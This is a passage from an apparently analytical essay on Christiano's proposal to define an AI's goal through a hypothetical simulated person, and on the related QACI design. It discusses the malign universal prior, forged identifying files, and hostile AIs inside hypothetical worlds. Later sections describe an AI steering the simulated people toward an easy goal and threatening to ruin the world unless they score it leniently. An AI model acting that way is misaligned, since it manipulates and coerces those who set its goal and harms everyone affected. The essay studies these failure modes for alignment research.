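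Yudkowsky originally suggested using these tests to exclude models that are people from the hypotheses an AI may consider. A U-maximizer couldn't work under that rule, because its goal refers to H, which is supposed to be a model of a person. A commenter proposed instead banning certain methods of considering a hypothesis, so that the AI could study abstract mathematical properties of the person but couldn't simulate the person in detail. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important. The revised rule would let the AI reason about H as a definition but not run it as a procedure.

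Such a ban makes the AI's predictions less accurate. If it limited the AI to 80 per cent confidence about the valley, committing would score 0.84 instead of 0.96. At 70 per cent, committing would score 0.76, so the AI would do better to keep both outcomes open and might never choose. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the danger of creating unaligned AI and the danger of mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration interact, and that avoiding both would be extremely hard once such systems exist. The ban is an example of this conflict, because it protects people who might exist inside the AI but leaves the AI less certain about what people outside it want.

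Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggest limiting how much energy or computation an AI can use. A limit would prevent the largest runs, but it would also restrict the AI's other work. It might have to be very strict, because simulating one brain for a year at the coarsest of the three levels takes about 6 per cent of the operations in the largest published estimate for a training run. Designers could instead tell the AI to stop searching once it finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. Bostrom explains that this might fail because the first such plan the AI thinks of might be to maximise its chance of success, using every resource it can get.

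The guide mentions preferences that make large investments less attractive, such as aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve. A short time horizon would discourage an AI from spending decades building computers. But it would also weaken the AI's reason to leave the valley alone, since much of the benefit of keeping both outcomes open comes later.

Designers could also confine the AI physically. The participant who described eventually friendly AI saw the idea as a reason to study confinement, because such an AI might be dangerous at first and safe later. Bostrom considers physical confinement easy to implement and compatible with most other safeguards, but says it makes the AI less useful. Successful confinement would stop the AI from dismantling a planet, but mind crime could still happen inside the box. An AI that doesn't model any other minds would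 avoid creating people by modelling them, but it also couldn't form useful beliefs about what a simulated human would want.

A less restrictive design would ban detailed simulations and have the AI get its evidence from living people, who can consent, refuse to answer and leave afterwards. The 2021 redesign moves in this direction because it relies on short-term predictions about people in the AI's surroundings. The main drawback is that this would be slow. Interviews take place at human speed, and nobody alive can report what they would think after a thousand years of reflection. The AI would have to keep its options open on questions that interviews can't settle for as long as people took to make up their minds.

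## Objections to what the simulated person would conclude

An AI that learned about the simulated subject only by interviewing living people would avoid the computation and possible cruelty of running the simulation. But it would still pursue the subject's conclusions, which might be bad. Better predictions wouldn't fix this. If the subject would go mad in the fortieth year, an AI that predicts well would act on the mad subject's conclusions.

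Early readers of Christiano's proposal raised several objections to what the simulated person would conclude. Nearly all of them apply even if nobody runs the simulation, because they concern what would happen in the hypothetical. But how the fault shows up and what the designers can do about it depend on whether anyone runs it.

### A century in a box

Christiano answered the worry about a resentful or mentally ill subject by arguing that a person with an unlimited computer would first build pleasant surroundings and find company. The reader who raised the worry had already seen problems with some simpler remedies. Designers can't simply cut out whatever parts of the brain produce boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the subject from the question or change their values. And if the simulation stops as soon as the subject answers, the subject may think about little except their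 approaching death.

If the simulated human is only a definition, the designers can easily solve that last problem by specifying that the subject's life continues forever after the answer. Nobody has to compute that life, whereas a team that runs the simulation has to compute every extra year.

It is harder to decide how comfortable the subject should be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But empathy seems to depend partly on our own capacity to suffer, so a subject who can't go hungry may care less about people who do. An adult subject would at least remember being hungry, though the memory might fade after a thousand comfortable years. Perhaps the model should include hunger but let the subject make decisions only when fed. Choosing among these options is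 a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one, and the subject's verdict may depend on it.

Christiano's reply still seems to answer the original complaint, since people who choose their own home and friends aren't in solitary confinement. But it depends heavily on what the subject does in the first few days, before they have any company.

### Small early choices

The same reader suspected that the process might be chaotic. Someone who begins by building a cabin in a forest may invite different company from someone who begins with a city, and that company will influence what they read and how they later change themselves. Some early decisions may be hard to reverse. Designing an entire environment might also alter the person's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might. A critic of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) similarly argued that a person's mood when they hear an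 argument can affect whether they trust it.

In the example of the valley that an AI could flood or protect, suppose the subject ends up favouring the dam in 60 per cent of the ways their early days could plausibly go, and protection in the other 40 per cent. Neither group of possible subjects is wiser than the other, so it seems reasonable to judge each action by its average score across all of them. These averages are the same as the earlier expected scores, which were 0.68 for the dam, 0.52 for protection and 0.80 for keeping both outcomes open.

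A team that runs the simulation once gets one verdict and no sign that it could have gone the other way. It builds the dam with a probability of 0.6 and protects the valley with a probability of 0.4, so on average it scores

0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.616.

When the simulation is run as a procedure, the flaw produces a wrong output, a confident answer to a question on which the subject has no settled view. Repeated runs with different early conditions would reveal the split in the subject's conclusions.

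In the definition use, the same flaw first appears as a wide spread of predictions. The AI can't tell which verdict the subject would reach, so it keeps both outcomes open and scores 0.80 on average. But Christiano's construction fixes every detail of the exchange between the subject and the computer, so only one verdict is correct, and the AI can raise its own expected score by finding out which. Once it does, it commits to that verdict, and the average falls to 0.616. Because its target was wrong, the AI has put effort into learning the result of something like a coin toss.

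| Arrangement | What happens to the valley | Average score across possible subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A team runs the simulation once and obeys | Dam (60%) or protection (40%) | 0.62 |
| The goal is one exact history, and the AI doesn't yet know the verdict | Both outcomes stay open | 0.80 |
| The goal is one exact history, and the AI has worked out the verdict | Dam (60%) or protection (40%) | 0.62 |
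| The goal is an average over many early histories | Both outcomes stay open | 0.80 |

The last row gives a possible remedy. An AI with that goal can't reduce the disagreement by thinking harder, because the disagreement is part of the goal.

Early choices would matter less if different reflections tended to reach the same conclusion. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* imagines the possible conclusions as a landscape where a traveller who has stopped on a lower hill would see a beacon on the highest one and walk on. The essay considers such convergence possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. It also warns that stopping on a lower hill could be disastrous because of Goodhart's law: a measure that roughly tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. A powerful AI that maximised a slightly wrong utility function might produce a world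 very different from the one it would produce with the right function.

Others accept the spread. One participant in the debate about CEV imagined a thousand immortal copies of Christiano living together comfortably, with an AI that acts only on plans supported by a large supermajority. Slightly different versions of this group might steer the future in very different directions, but the participant would be fairly happy with one picked at random. That seems reasonable if the possible verdicts are all decent, as they are in the valley. A 60–40 split isn't a large supermajority, so this AI would leave the valley alone. The spread is much more worrying if a few of the early histories end in cruelty or madness.

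Another participant expected the results of reflection to be fairly stable at first, say for someone twice as clever as a human who thinks for ten times as long, but not to converge on a single answer as the resources grow. On this view, the designers should stop at a moderate amount of reflection, whereas Christiano's proposal uses an unlimited computer.

### Unlimited power in one person's hands

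A person who controls everything around them might never start work on the question. One reader imagined the subject innocently creating an attractive companion and deteriorating from there, and thought the temptation to put off the question indefinitely would be tremendous.

Delay alone matters much less when the simulation is only a definition than when it is actually run. Nobody outside is waiting for a hypothetical person, so if the subject spends ten thousand years at parties and then a thousand at work, U is as good as if they had started at once, provided the parties haven't changed the subject's values. But in the plan where an AI yields control after N cycles, the parties would use up cycles needed for the work.

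An endless delay ruins both uses, because no answer ever comes. One reader suggested a partial fix that works only for a definition. The designers could stop every program after a fixed number of steps but give the computer a special instruction that reveals, in a single step, whether any program would ever halt. No real machine can have such an instruction, but T only has to be well defined. The subject could then learn the results of enormous computations without the risk of hanging the terminal. The reader thought this would make U only a little harder for the AI to reason about. The fix doesn't help if the subject never answers, which would require a deadline.

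Another reader thought the task was far too hard for one person, even one who worked steadily. The subject has to create emulations of people who don't yet exist in the simulated world, organise them into a productive society, and stop everyone's values from drifting, including the subject's own. A comment on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI*, a discussion of a later design, suggests one way this could go wrong. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play, and some of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. A society of uploads might, for example, settle on a doctrine in its first century because anyone who questioned it lost friends.

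The subject doesn't have to found this society quickly. They could create one colleague, see how that goes, and keep an untouched copy of themselves from the first day to judge whether later generations have drifted. But the later generations might not listen to the copy.

The designers could also start with several minds. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that compares CEV with older ideas in moral philosophy, describes a version inspired by Bostrom. It simulates one person developing from different starting times and along different paths, then appoints some of the resulting versions of that person to a parliament that votes and trades. This prevents one bad path from deciding everything. But if most paths drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random will mostly contain mad people. A commenter added that members might drag out the debate just to prolong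 their existence.

If the simulated society became a tyranny during a run, its victims might really suffer, but a team watching the run could stop it. If the society were only defined and never run, it would have no victims inside it, but the AI would pursue what the tyrant wanted for everyone in the real world.

### A subject who knows they are hypothetical

Christiano himself pointed out that someone who found apparently infinite computers around them would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected this to change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. The simulated person might decide that such people matter as much as anyone, or that nothing in their own surroundings matters, including any cruelty there.

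This objection applies mainly when the simulated person is part of a definition. A person running on a real machine isn't hypothetical, and the team can truthfully tell them so. Their computer is also finite, so it doesn't suggest to them that they are hypothetical. In a definition, the designers can record a volunteer who already understands the plan, which makes the discovery less upsetting but doesn't determine what the volunteer will conclude from it.

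The problem is worse if people's considered values turn out to be largely selfish. The subject would eventually realise this, and when they asked for what was best "for me", "me" would refer to the simulated person, not to anyone living. One reader feared that the simulated people would then make the AI value them instead of us. Even a subject who counted everyone equally could create so many simulated people that the living would hardly matter.

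If the simulation were being run, selfish simulated people could tell the AI to keep their hardware going. In a definition they don't exist, so the AI can benefit them only by running the simulation. They could therefore set U to reward the AI for doing so, even though the designers chose a definition to avoid running anything.

The reader who raised this noted that CEV has the same difficulty, and nobody in the discussion solved it. The designers could instead ask the subject what they would want for the person who was recorded and for everyone living alongside that person. This would help if the subject had misunderstood whom "me" referred to, but a subject who understands the question and would still rather benefit themselves can ignore the new wording.

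### Ideal advisers

Philosophers who study well-being made a similar change to their question, for a different reason. Several define a person's good as what an ideal version of that person would advise the actual person to pursue. The ideal version is fully informed because people can want things that are bad for them out of ignorance, such as a drink from a glass they don't know contains bleach. The definition uses the ideal version's advice rather than its own wants because the two can differ. A person who wants to see a film should look up the times, but their fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* traces the underlying idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Connie Rosati (1995) called such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*.

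Objections to ideal adviser theories help identify which problems come from the hypothetical itself. Nobody proposes to build an ideal adviser, so these objections can't depend on the cost or danger of running one.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. He argues that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Mark Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, 1999). For instance, someone who can never run out of time may no longer understand why a free afternoon is precious.

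Sobel also thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can prevent a person from approaching the next with an open mind. The adviser could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but they would then judge every life from a viewpoint very different from the one they had while living it.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. An agent following any ethical system may err in some situations, so the same demand would count against every system. Murphy similarly suggests that a theory that required less than full information might escape the objection. This is a good reply for AI designers, who need a verdict that leads to a good future and can tolerate some errors in comparing lives.

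Sobel also worries that an adviser used to a far better existence might see an ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answered that the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky blamed the conclusion on a known inconsistency in human judgement. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so the adviser sees an ordinary life as an enormous loss. Any process that made human preferences consistent would have to remove this effect anyway. But Christiano's construction starts with an ordinary human brain and includes no such step, so the subject would have to notice the bias and correct it.

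Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. As Kurt Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, people may not care about the things their advisers care about. They may also have ideals about what kind of person to become that conflict with their present motives, and Rosati thinks the theory can't handle these properly. Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replies that ideals are themselves part of a person's motives, so the theory can take them into account. The subject in Christiano's construction would also keep their ideals and could refuse changes that violated them. But this reassures only the subject, because everybody else would have to live with advice from a person whose ideals they never shared.

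In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the wider view that what people should value depends on what their idealised selves would value. He had found the view attractive but came to doubt that it could provide a privileged and authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. One of his reasons is that it makes people too passive. He argues that at some point they have to create the person they would become instead of trying to approximate that person. In the valley example, if early choices decide whether the subject favours the dam, there may be no further fact about which subject is the real one, and someone has to choose.

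Carlsmith accepts that people can choose to give a hypothetical person's attitudes more or less authority, which suggests a reply. Designers who adopt U are making such a choice, and they need to claim only that they prefer the subject's verdict to the alternatives, not that it is the true one. But they are also choosing for everyone else, and they may not be able to change their minds later.

### Correcting a bad verdict

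A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who uses a watch to explain why anyone would want ideal conditions. People check a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch displays. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, the designers choose good conditions for the simulated person's reflection because they hope the verdict will match something they already care about. But the AI's goal is the verdict itself, so it has no reason to regard any verdict as mistaken. The designers therefore have to check the conditions before they give the AI that goal.

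The one clear advantage of running the simulation is that a team that sees the subject becoming bitter in the tenth year can stop, change the surroundings and start again. The team loses this advantage if it hands the run to an AI that nobody can interrupt. With a definition, the AI forms beliefs about the conclusion directly, so the team cannot watch the subject develop. The definition must therefore be right beforehand or include its own means of correction.

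In Christiano's version, the simulated people can score the AI for replacing itself with a different kind of agent or for deferring to living people. But this safeguard relies on the people whose judgement is in doubt. The designers could instead write into the AI's goal, U, that a verdict counts only if living people don't object after hearing the AI explain it. U would then depend partly on real events, which would give the AI a reason to influence what those people hear.

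A reader in 2012 suggested running basic sanity checks on the definition before relying on it. If emulation becomes available, a team could run short versions of the simulation with different surroundings and companions, see which ones lead to misery or feuds, and revise the definition before giving it to an AI. Such tests would catch a subject who breaks down in the first year, but they would be too short to detect values that drift over a thousand years.

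## Does the definition pick out the right person, and can it be gamed?

Tests of the subject's surroundings and companions are useful only if H is the person the designers recorded. A technician with a working upload can check this by asking it about its childhood and comparing its answers with what relatives remember. Christiano's definition offers no such check, because it consists of a recording and a rule for choosing a model that fits it. If the rule chooses a model of something other than the person, the AI's goal depends on that model's output.

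### The shortest program that fits the recording

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the recorded inputs to a volunteer's senses and y₁, …, yₙ the volunteer's responses. H is then the shortest program p for which

p(x₁, …, xₜ) = yₜ for every t from 1 to n.

This rule excludes a program that simply stores the recording and plays it back, because the stored copy would make the program very long.

Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before he published the proposal, that the shortest program might describe much more than one person. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best specification of someone's behaviour may be essentially a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding that person in it.

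This is less absurd than it sounds, because length counts only the bits in the program, however long the program takes to run. A direct description of a brain with 100 trillion connections needs about 10^14 bits, even at one bit per connection. It takes only 356 bits to single out one cubic millimetre and one second in the history of the observable universe. The program would need more bits than that in practice, since it also has to turn the physics at that spot into a record of what somebody did and, if physics involves chance, specify how the relevant chance events turned out. But it could grow a great deal before it was as long as the direct description.

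A program of this kind could match the recording perfectly and still be useless as H. It outputs what the volunteer did at each moment of real history, so it doesn't need to use x₁, …, xₙ. When T shows H a display that the volunteer never saw, the program can ignore it and output what the volunteer did after the recording stopped, in which case H would never respond to its computer.

The designers could exclude simulations of whole universes by limiting how long the program may run. But a strict limit would favour crude imitations of the volunteer over a slow, faithful emulation. Christiano thought such changes might fix particular hazards, but he saw no general solution.

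A preference for simple explanations also fails at the related problem of separating people's wishes from their mistakes. Researchers have proved that some of the simplest ways to divide a person's behaviour into what they want and how they pursue it are absurd. Christiano's construction avoids this difficulty because H only has to behave like the volunteer and can sort out its own wishes during the reflection.

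### Other minds inside the program

Christiano also warned in 2011 of a worse possibility, that the shortest program might describe a world where a powerful agent is simulating the volunteer, and might output whatever that agent reports. The agent could report the volunteer's behaviour accurately until the recording ends and then report whatever suits its own purposes.

In 2016 he developed this into a general argument about the universal prior, a rule for assigning a probability to any string of symbols before seeing evidence. It considers every program that runs without input and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

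M(x) = the sum of 2^(−L(p)) over all programs p that print x.

Solomonoff induction predicts what follows 0101 by comparing M(01010) with M(01011). If a program that predicts 0 is one bit shorter than a program that predicts 1, and all other programs are negligible, the probability of 0 is two thirds. Christiano's rule for H instead takes the shortest program and discards the rest, so if a program that doesn't model the intended person is one bit shorter than the one that does, it becomes H.

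Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the same prior) uses an invented programming language to show why the shortest program may work in a roundabout way. The language is Python, except that programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. A program with 1,000 letters would therefore need 10,000 if written directly, but only about 1,040 if the programmer typed "exec" the long way and quoted the rest. Almost every short program in this language is ordinary Python run through "exec", so it loses any safety feature that the new language has and Python lacks.

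Another universe could serve as "exec". Xu lists four programs that would predict what someone types. The first simulates the person and the room, the second the whole Earth, the third our universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The fourth is the shortest if that other universe has much simpler laws and its inhabitants find the person.

Very simple laws can produce complicated worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off the output might together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that a program needs at least a million bytes to match everything people would know when they used the prior for an important decision. On these figures,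 the description of the other universe is a negligible part of the total length.

The inhabitants of a simulated world might work out that their physics is simple enough for their world to carry weight in other people's predictions. They would then have a reason to make their program's output predict well until an important decision depends on it, and then change it. This change needs no extra code, since it results from the inhabitants' own plans. They also don't have to predict everything well. Xu suggests that they might concentrate on the one universe in a million, or in a billion, that uses a version of the prior favourable to them, and on the one decision in a thousand that matters. This would multiply their influence there by between 10^9 and 10^12, which is equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. A definition that sets the goal of a very powerful AI would be an obvious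 target for them.

Christiano later restated the argument in an exchange with a critic, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He imagined that our descendants discover that physics matches a Turing machine with 22 states, and suspect that they exist only because someone is using the universal prior. There might be a 1 per cent chance that they try to influence that person, which would reduce their weight by only about 7 bits. They could then arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a message, or build a quadrillion cameras, hoping that the program reads its output from one of them.

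The critic replied that the inhabitants can't see what their world outputs. If the program has 80 output instructions, each equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and the inhabitants can't tell which is the real one. The critic added that changing the output would be close to suicide, because people stop using a program once it predicts badly. Christiano answered that a program that reads the right camera on Earth needs just as much luck. He argued that most possible output rules produce garbage, and that far more of the rest would pick up a signal a civilisation had deliberately made conspicuous than would pick up one ordinary camera. The inhabitants can also send the same signal in many ways at once.

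The critic's best point, I think many readers will agree, concerns the focus on important decisions.

A short program could apply the same focus without simulating a civilisation. It would have the same advantage and would contain nobody who could betray anyone. Christiano thinks this program would be longer than one that leaves the task to a simulated civilisation. The critic accepts that intuitions on this can reasonably differ, and nobody can settle the question by measuring the programs.

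*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also questions whether the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it, since they have far less computing power than using it would require. A reply to the post says that gaps like this are common, because some methods of solving a problem are far more efficient than others. Supporters of the definition can hardly deny that such a gap is possible, because they expect a U-maximizer to form useful beliefs about a reflection it could never compute. The inhabitants of a simple universe would need a similar ability.

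A verified upload would remove the problem with H. Technicians who built the program from a scan would know where it came from, and they could write its code into the definition in place of the search. They would need to run the upload only enough to check that it works, without running the long reflection. But the designers would have to wait for emulation, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

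The upload wouldn't correct the AI's own beliefs. In 2012 Christiano worried that an AI that used a universal prior to understand its surroundings might conclude that it was in a simulation and act to please whoever was running the simulation. One proposed remedy for such worries is to build an AI that always acts as if it were outside any simulation. That might protect the AI's beliefs, but it wouldn't change which program is the shortest one that matches the recording.

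### A random file as an address

QACI searches for the person inside a mathematical model of the world, instead of searching for a program that imitates them. Leake and Persson, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, published a detailed formula for it in 2023.

Before the main part of the AI starts, its code generates a large random file, perhaps a gigabyte, and sends it to a user. The user spends a day at the computer and sends back an answer of the same length. The random file, called the question, serves to identify the user, because a given random gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, is extremely unlikely to appear anywhere else by accident. It contains no information about the user's values. The AI's goal then depends on what the user would have sent back if the file had instead contained a request such as "return a good scoring of actions".

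The formula considers many possible universes, each with a starting state and laws. To find the question in one of them, it uses pairs of short programs, f and g. The program f takes a state of the world, ω, and splits it into the file, b, and everything else, τ. The program g puts a file and the rest of the world back together. If

f(ω) = (b, τ),

then g(b′, τ) is the same world with the file b′ in place of b. This supplies what the whole-universe version of H lacked, which is a way to show the person something new.

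Many pairs of programs could do this, so the formula weights them. Roughly,

weight = simplicity of f and g × shared past ÷ running time.

"Shared past" measures how much history the altered world shares with the real one. It gives little weight to a program g that inserts the new file by constructing a world where the user never existed. Two more recordings, one made before the question and one made between the question and the AI's launch, help identify the right place and time.

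The formula then searches the future of the altered world for the answer. That future contains many files, so the user marks the right one with a signature, a long code calculated from the answer and the question together. The formula treats the signed answer as a mathematical function that scores every possible action. It averages these scores over all the universes and locations that fit, and the AI chooses the action it expects to have the highest average.

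### Many days in place of a long reflection

Nobody can work out what a powerful AI should do in a day. QACI therefore lets the user answer with a mathematical expression that contains another query. If A(q) is the answer to a question q, and each answer consists of notes for the next day, then

r₁ = A(opening request), r₂ = A(r₁), r₃ = A(r₂), …

until some version of the user returns a finished score for every action. Each version begins with the same memories and knows about the earlier days only from the notes. The signature takes up about 268 megabytes, which leaves roughly 730 megabytes of a one-gigabyte file, or enough room for several hundred long novels. The user could also ask for fifty separate lines of work and have a later version compare them.

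One reader called the design a minor variation on HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") and thought it had largely the same problems. HCH is an earlier idea in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers as that person would if they had the same machine's help. In the design's chain of millions of days, one version of the user will be hit by a truck, and another will drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send back nonsense. The design's author suggested putting slightly different requests to 1,000 versions at each step and filtering out missing or garbled answers.

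That wouldn't necessarily stop a hostile AI. Each query refers to a whole world, in which somebody else might launch a dangerous AI during the day. If this AI realised that it was in a hypothetical world, it could take over the user's computer and send an answer that makes the real AI serve its own goal. The author conceded that such an AI might defeat the 1,000 versions too, and could only hope that none would appear during that time.

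Another critic doubted that the altered worlds are well enough understood to build a goal on. The author replied that the formula may define them wrongly, but it does define them. This is true, but a precise formula that refers to the wrong world is no safer than a vague one. The critic suggested that the AI remain uncertain about how to define such worlds and consider how people would want it to reason about them.

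### Forged files

The random file reliably identifies the user only if nobody else can copy it. An agent that obtained the file could place it in front of a creature that would answer in the agent's favour, and the formula might then pick out that creature instead of the user. This could happen on Earth after the AI's launch, or in a distant universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

Leake and Persson try to prevent this by having the formula give priority to the matches closest in time to the recordings that anchor the search, so it picks the original over a copy that an attacker makes a year later. The simplicity requirement also helps, because a program that contained its own copy of the file would be 8 billion bits longer than one that finds the file in the world. An attacker who didn't know the file would have to forge all 2^8,000,000,000 possible files and could put only a tiny share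 of their effort into each.

The rule about time works well against later copies in our own universe, but much less well against a simulated copy of our history in another universe, because it has its own timeline and its file can appear at the right moment. The formula would then have to select our universe on other grounds, such as simplicity, and the argument about the universal prior applies again. When a reader raised forgeries by aliens against an earlier version of QACI, the author wasn't confident of having an answer either, and suggested that cryptography might help.

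The programs that search for the answer could also calculate a valid signature themselves and so "find" an answer that nobody wrote. Leake and Persson make this less attractive by requiring the calculation to take a lot of computing, but they leave for later a formal way to check that neither these programs nor the AI performs it. They also hadn't settled how to combine scores from different hypotheses. Work on the idea continued at least into 2024, when *The formal goal is a pointer* defended it against common misunderstandings.

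A verified upload of the user would make this machinery unnecessary. A technician could type in a different question and read the reply, and a forged file elsewhere in the universe would make no difference. The upload would also be safe from a rival AI in an imagined world. However, QACI gives the user a whole world to work in, with colleagues and libraries, while a team running an upload would have to build an environment for it.

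### Can the AI influence the person who sets its goal?

Even if the definition picks out the right person, the AI might influence what that person decides. In Christiano's simpler version, the simulated people study the AI's behaviour and then set the number U. A reader pointed out in 2012 that the AI could exploit this by behaving in whatever way leads them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy instead of a good one. The reader came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the simulated person outputs.

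Another participant replied that the AI can't influence a program that ignores it. The program should take no input and deliver its result blindly. It should also avoid running a model of the AI, for the same reason it should avoid running any other dangerous AI. The participant compared this to the problem of keeping an AI in a box, except that here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out.

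Complete blindness doesn't work if the output is a single number. The AI can choose between actions only if U depends on them, so Christiano's version has to let the AI in at some point. The participant's solution was to separate two stages. In the first, the simulated people write a scoring rule, s, without considering what this particular AI will do. In the second, the rule is applied to the AI's action, a:

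U = s(a).

The AI can still raise U by choosing a better action, as the designers intend, but it can't influence the choice of s.

The stages may be hard to keep apart. The simulated people know why they are there, and they can think about the AI without running a model of it. One participant thought Christiano would see the separation as a rule of thumb that the simulated people could drop once they were powerful enough. They might want to examine the AI to find a number that would make it rebuild itself as a safer one. That seems reasonable if they already understand how to study the AI without being influenced by it, but the AI's goal depends on them not trying this too early.

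QACI is better protected here. The user's real day ends before the AI starts, and the output is a score for every action, so it can be useful even if the user never models the AI. But later versions of the user in the chain can still think about the AI and might give in to it.

### A trade between the AI and the simulated people

Another participant suggested viewing Christiano's proposal as a trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about U, which is a fact about the hypothetical world of H and T, while the people in that world care about ours but can't act in it. The hope is that the AI will make our world very good and they will give U a high value in return. The two sides can't communicate, so each relies on predicting what the other will do.

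A trade can have bad terms. Suppose the best world the AI can build is worth 0.9 to the simulated people, a mediocre world 0.5, and a ruined one 0. They can score strictly, setting U to what the world is worth, or leniently, setting U to 1 for any world worth at least 0.5.

| What the AI does | Worth to the simulated people | U with strict scoring | U with lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the best world it can | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
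| Builds a mediocre world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ruins the world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the simulated people commit to strict scoring, the AI gets its highest score by building the world worth 0.9. But the AI might have a policy of ruining the world under strict scoring and building a mediocre one worth 0.5 under lenient scoring. People who predict this policy and then choose their best response will score leniently, because a mediocre world is better than a ruined one. The AI then scores 1 instead of 0.9, and our world is worth 0.5 instead of 0.9.

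An unlimited computer doesn't protect the simulated people from this threat, and may expose them to it, because the threat works only if they predict it. The AI would lose 0.9 by carrying out the threat, so it gains from the policy only if they would give in. They are safer if they commit to strict scoring before they look at what the AI would do, which is another reason to write the rule blindly. Leake and Persson consider a related precaution, a bargaining method meant to make threats between different scoring functions harder.

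A team that runs a verified upload on its own hardware can have the scoring rule finished before it builds the AI. The upload might still imagine a future AI and worry about its threats, but it couldn't predict a much more capable AI in detail on a finite computer. The team could also check its records to see whether such worries had changed the rule. This protection disappears if the AI runs the upload itself, as in the plan where the AI yields control after N cycles, because the AI would control the hardware. The designers would then have to make sure it couldn't alter the upload or choose what the upload sees.

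## Do writers confuse the two uses?

Some writers do confuse the two uses, although several remarks that look confused are loosely worded or make a fair point. One way to check a writer's objection is to ask who runs the simulation in their account, then restate the objection so that nobody runs it. An objection about missing hardware then makes no sense, but an objection that the subject would go mad still makes sense, because a hypothetical person can go mad too.

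A critic who argues that an AI given the definition would run the simulation anyway isn't confusing the two uses. The 2012 reader who feared that the AI might use up the universe by running the simulation understood the definition and was predicting what an AI would do with it.

### Readers in 2012

The clearest case of confusion is the comment that compared Christiano's plan to a city on the moon. Its writer complained of "nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware", but another participant pointed out that the plan does not require running the simulations.

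The same comment also describes the definition correctly. The reader imagined a team in a hurry that gets a few petaflops of computing power and gives its AI a wish, written years earlier, to do what the team's members would do if they had hundreds of years to think. Five petaflops is 5 × 10^15 operations a second. On such a machine, an emulation at Sandberg and Bostrom's coarsest level would run 200 times slower than a real brain, so a century of thought would take 20,000 years. The team could use the wish only if the AI reasoned about it without running the emulation, and then the uploads that the reader objected to would never exist.

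Part of the reader's complaint still holds after it is restated. The reader also wanted living researchers to work on the problem directly, which is a point about where to put effort. The post *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, written just after Christiano's announcement, makes this case in more detail. It proposes using neuroscience to find out how people make decisions, idealising that procedure by its own criteria, and giving the AI the resulting values. It complains that Christiano only formalised outsourcing this work to a group of uploads.

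"Outsourcing" fairly describes both uses, since Christiano deliberately left the philosophy to H. But a hypothetical H never does the work, so the AI has to estimate what H would have concluded, and so do some of the thinking itself.

Other comments assumed that the AI runs simulations of people. One asked what would happen if it decided to simulate Hitler, but the designers, not the AI, choose whom to record. Another predicted that the computer would neglect living people because the simulated ones would outnumber them. That could happen if the simulated people set U to reward the AI for running them, but the commenter didn't argue this and assumed from the start that the machine was already running many people.

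The reader who expected the AI to prove its actions friendly made the opposite mistake. This reader asked what would happen to U once people had modified themselves, since H describes a present-day brain. Someone replied that H only starts the process and may go on to simulate the kinds of minds people turn into. The reader answered that these simulations don't run and the AI mostly just reasons about them, so U must become "increasingly obsolete".

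This reader understood that nobody runs the simulation but wrongly concluded that what happens in it can't affect U. What happens in it determines U even though nobody runs it, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) includes primes that nobody has found. Only the AI's estimate of U can go out of date. An AI that studied people once and then stopped would know little about what modified people value, but one that kept watching would have better evidence every year, because it could study the modified people themselves.

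Some participants noticed that the wording was causing trouble. One asked whether it mattered if the simulated people output a utility function or simply ran it themselves. Another objected to talk of "running", because the value the AI tries to raise might come from an abstract definition rather than the state of any program. One of them also warned that outsiders would misunderstand "utility function", since Christiano's U takes no description of the world as input.

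The plan in which an AI yields control after N cycles made the discussion harder to follow, because the participant who suggested it introduced it as a simplified version of Christiano's proposal even though its AI actually runs the uploads. Another participant then defended Christiano's AI against the charge that it would destroy the world, and learned that the charge hadn't been about Christiano's proposal specifically. Both understood the two plans, but for a few messages they were discussing different ones.

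### Christiano's wording

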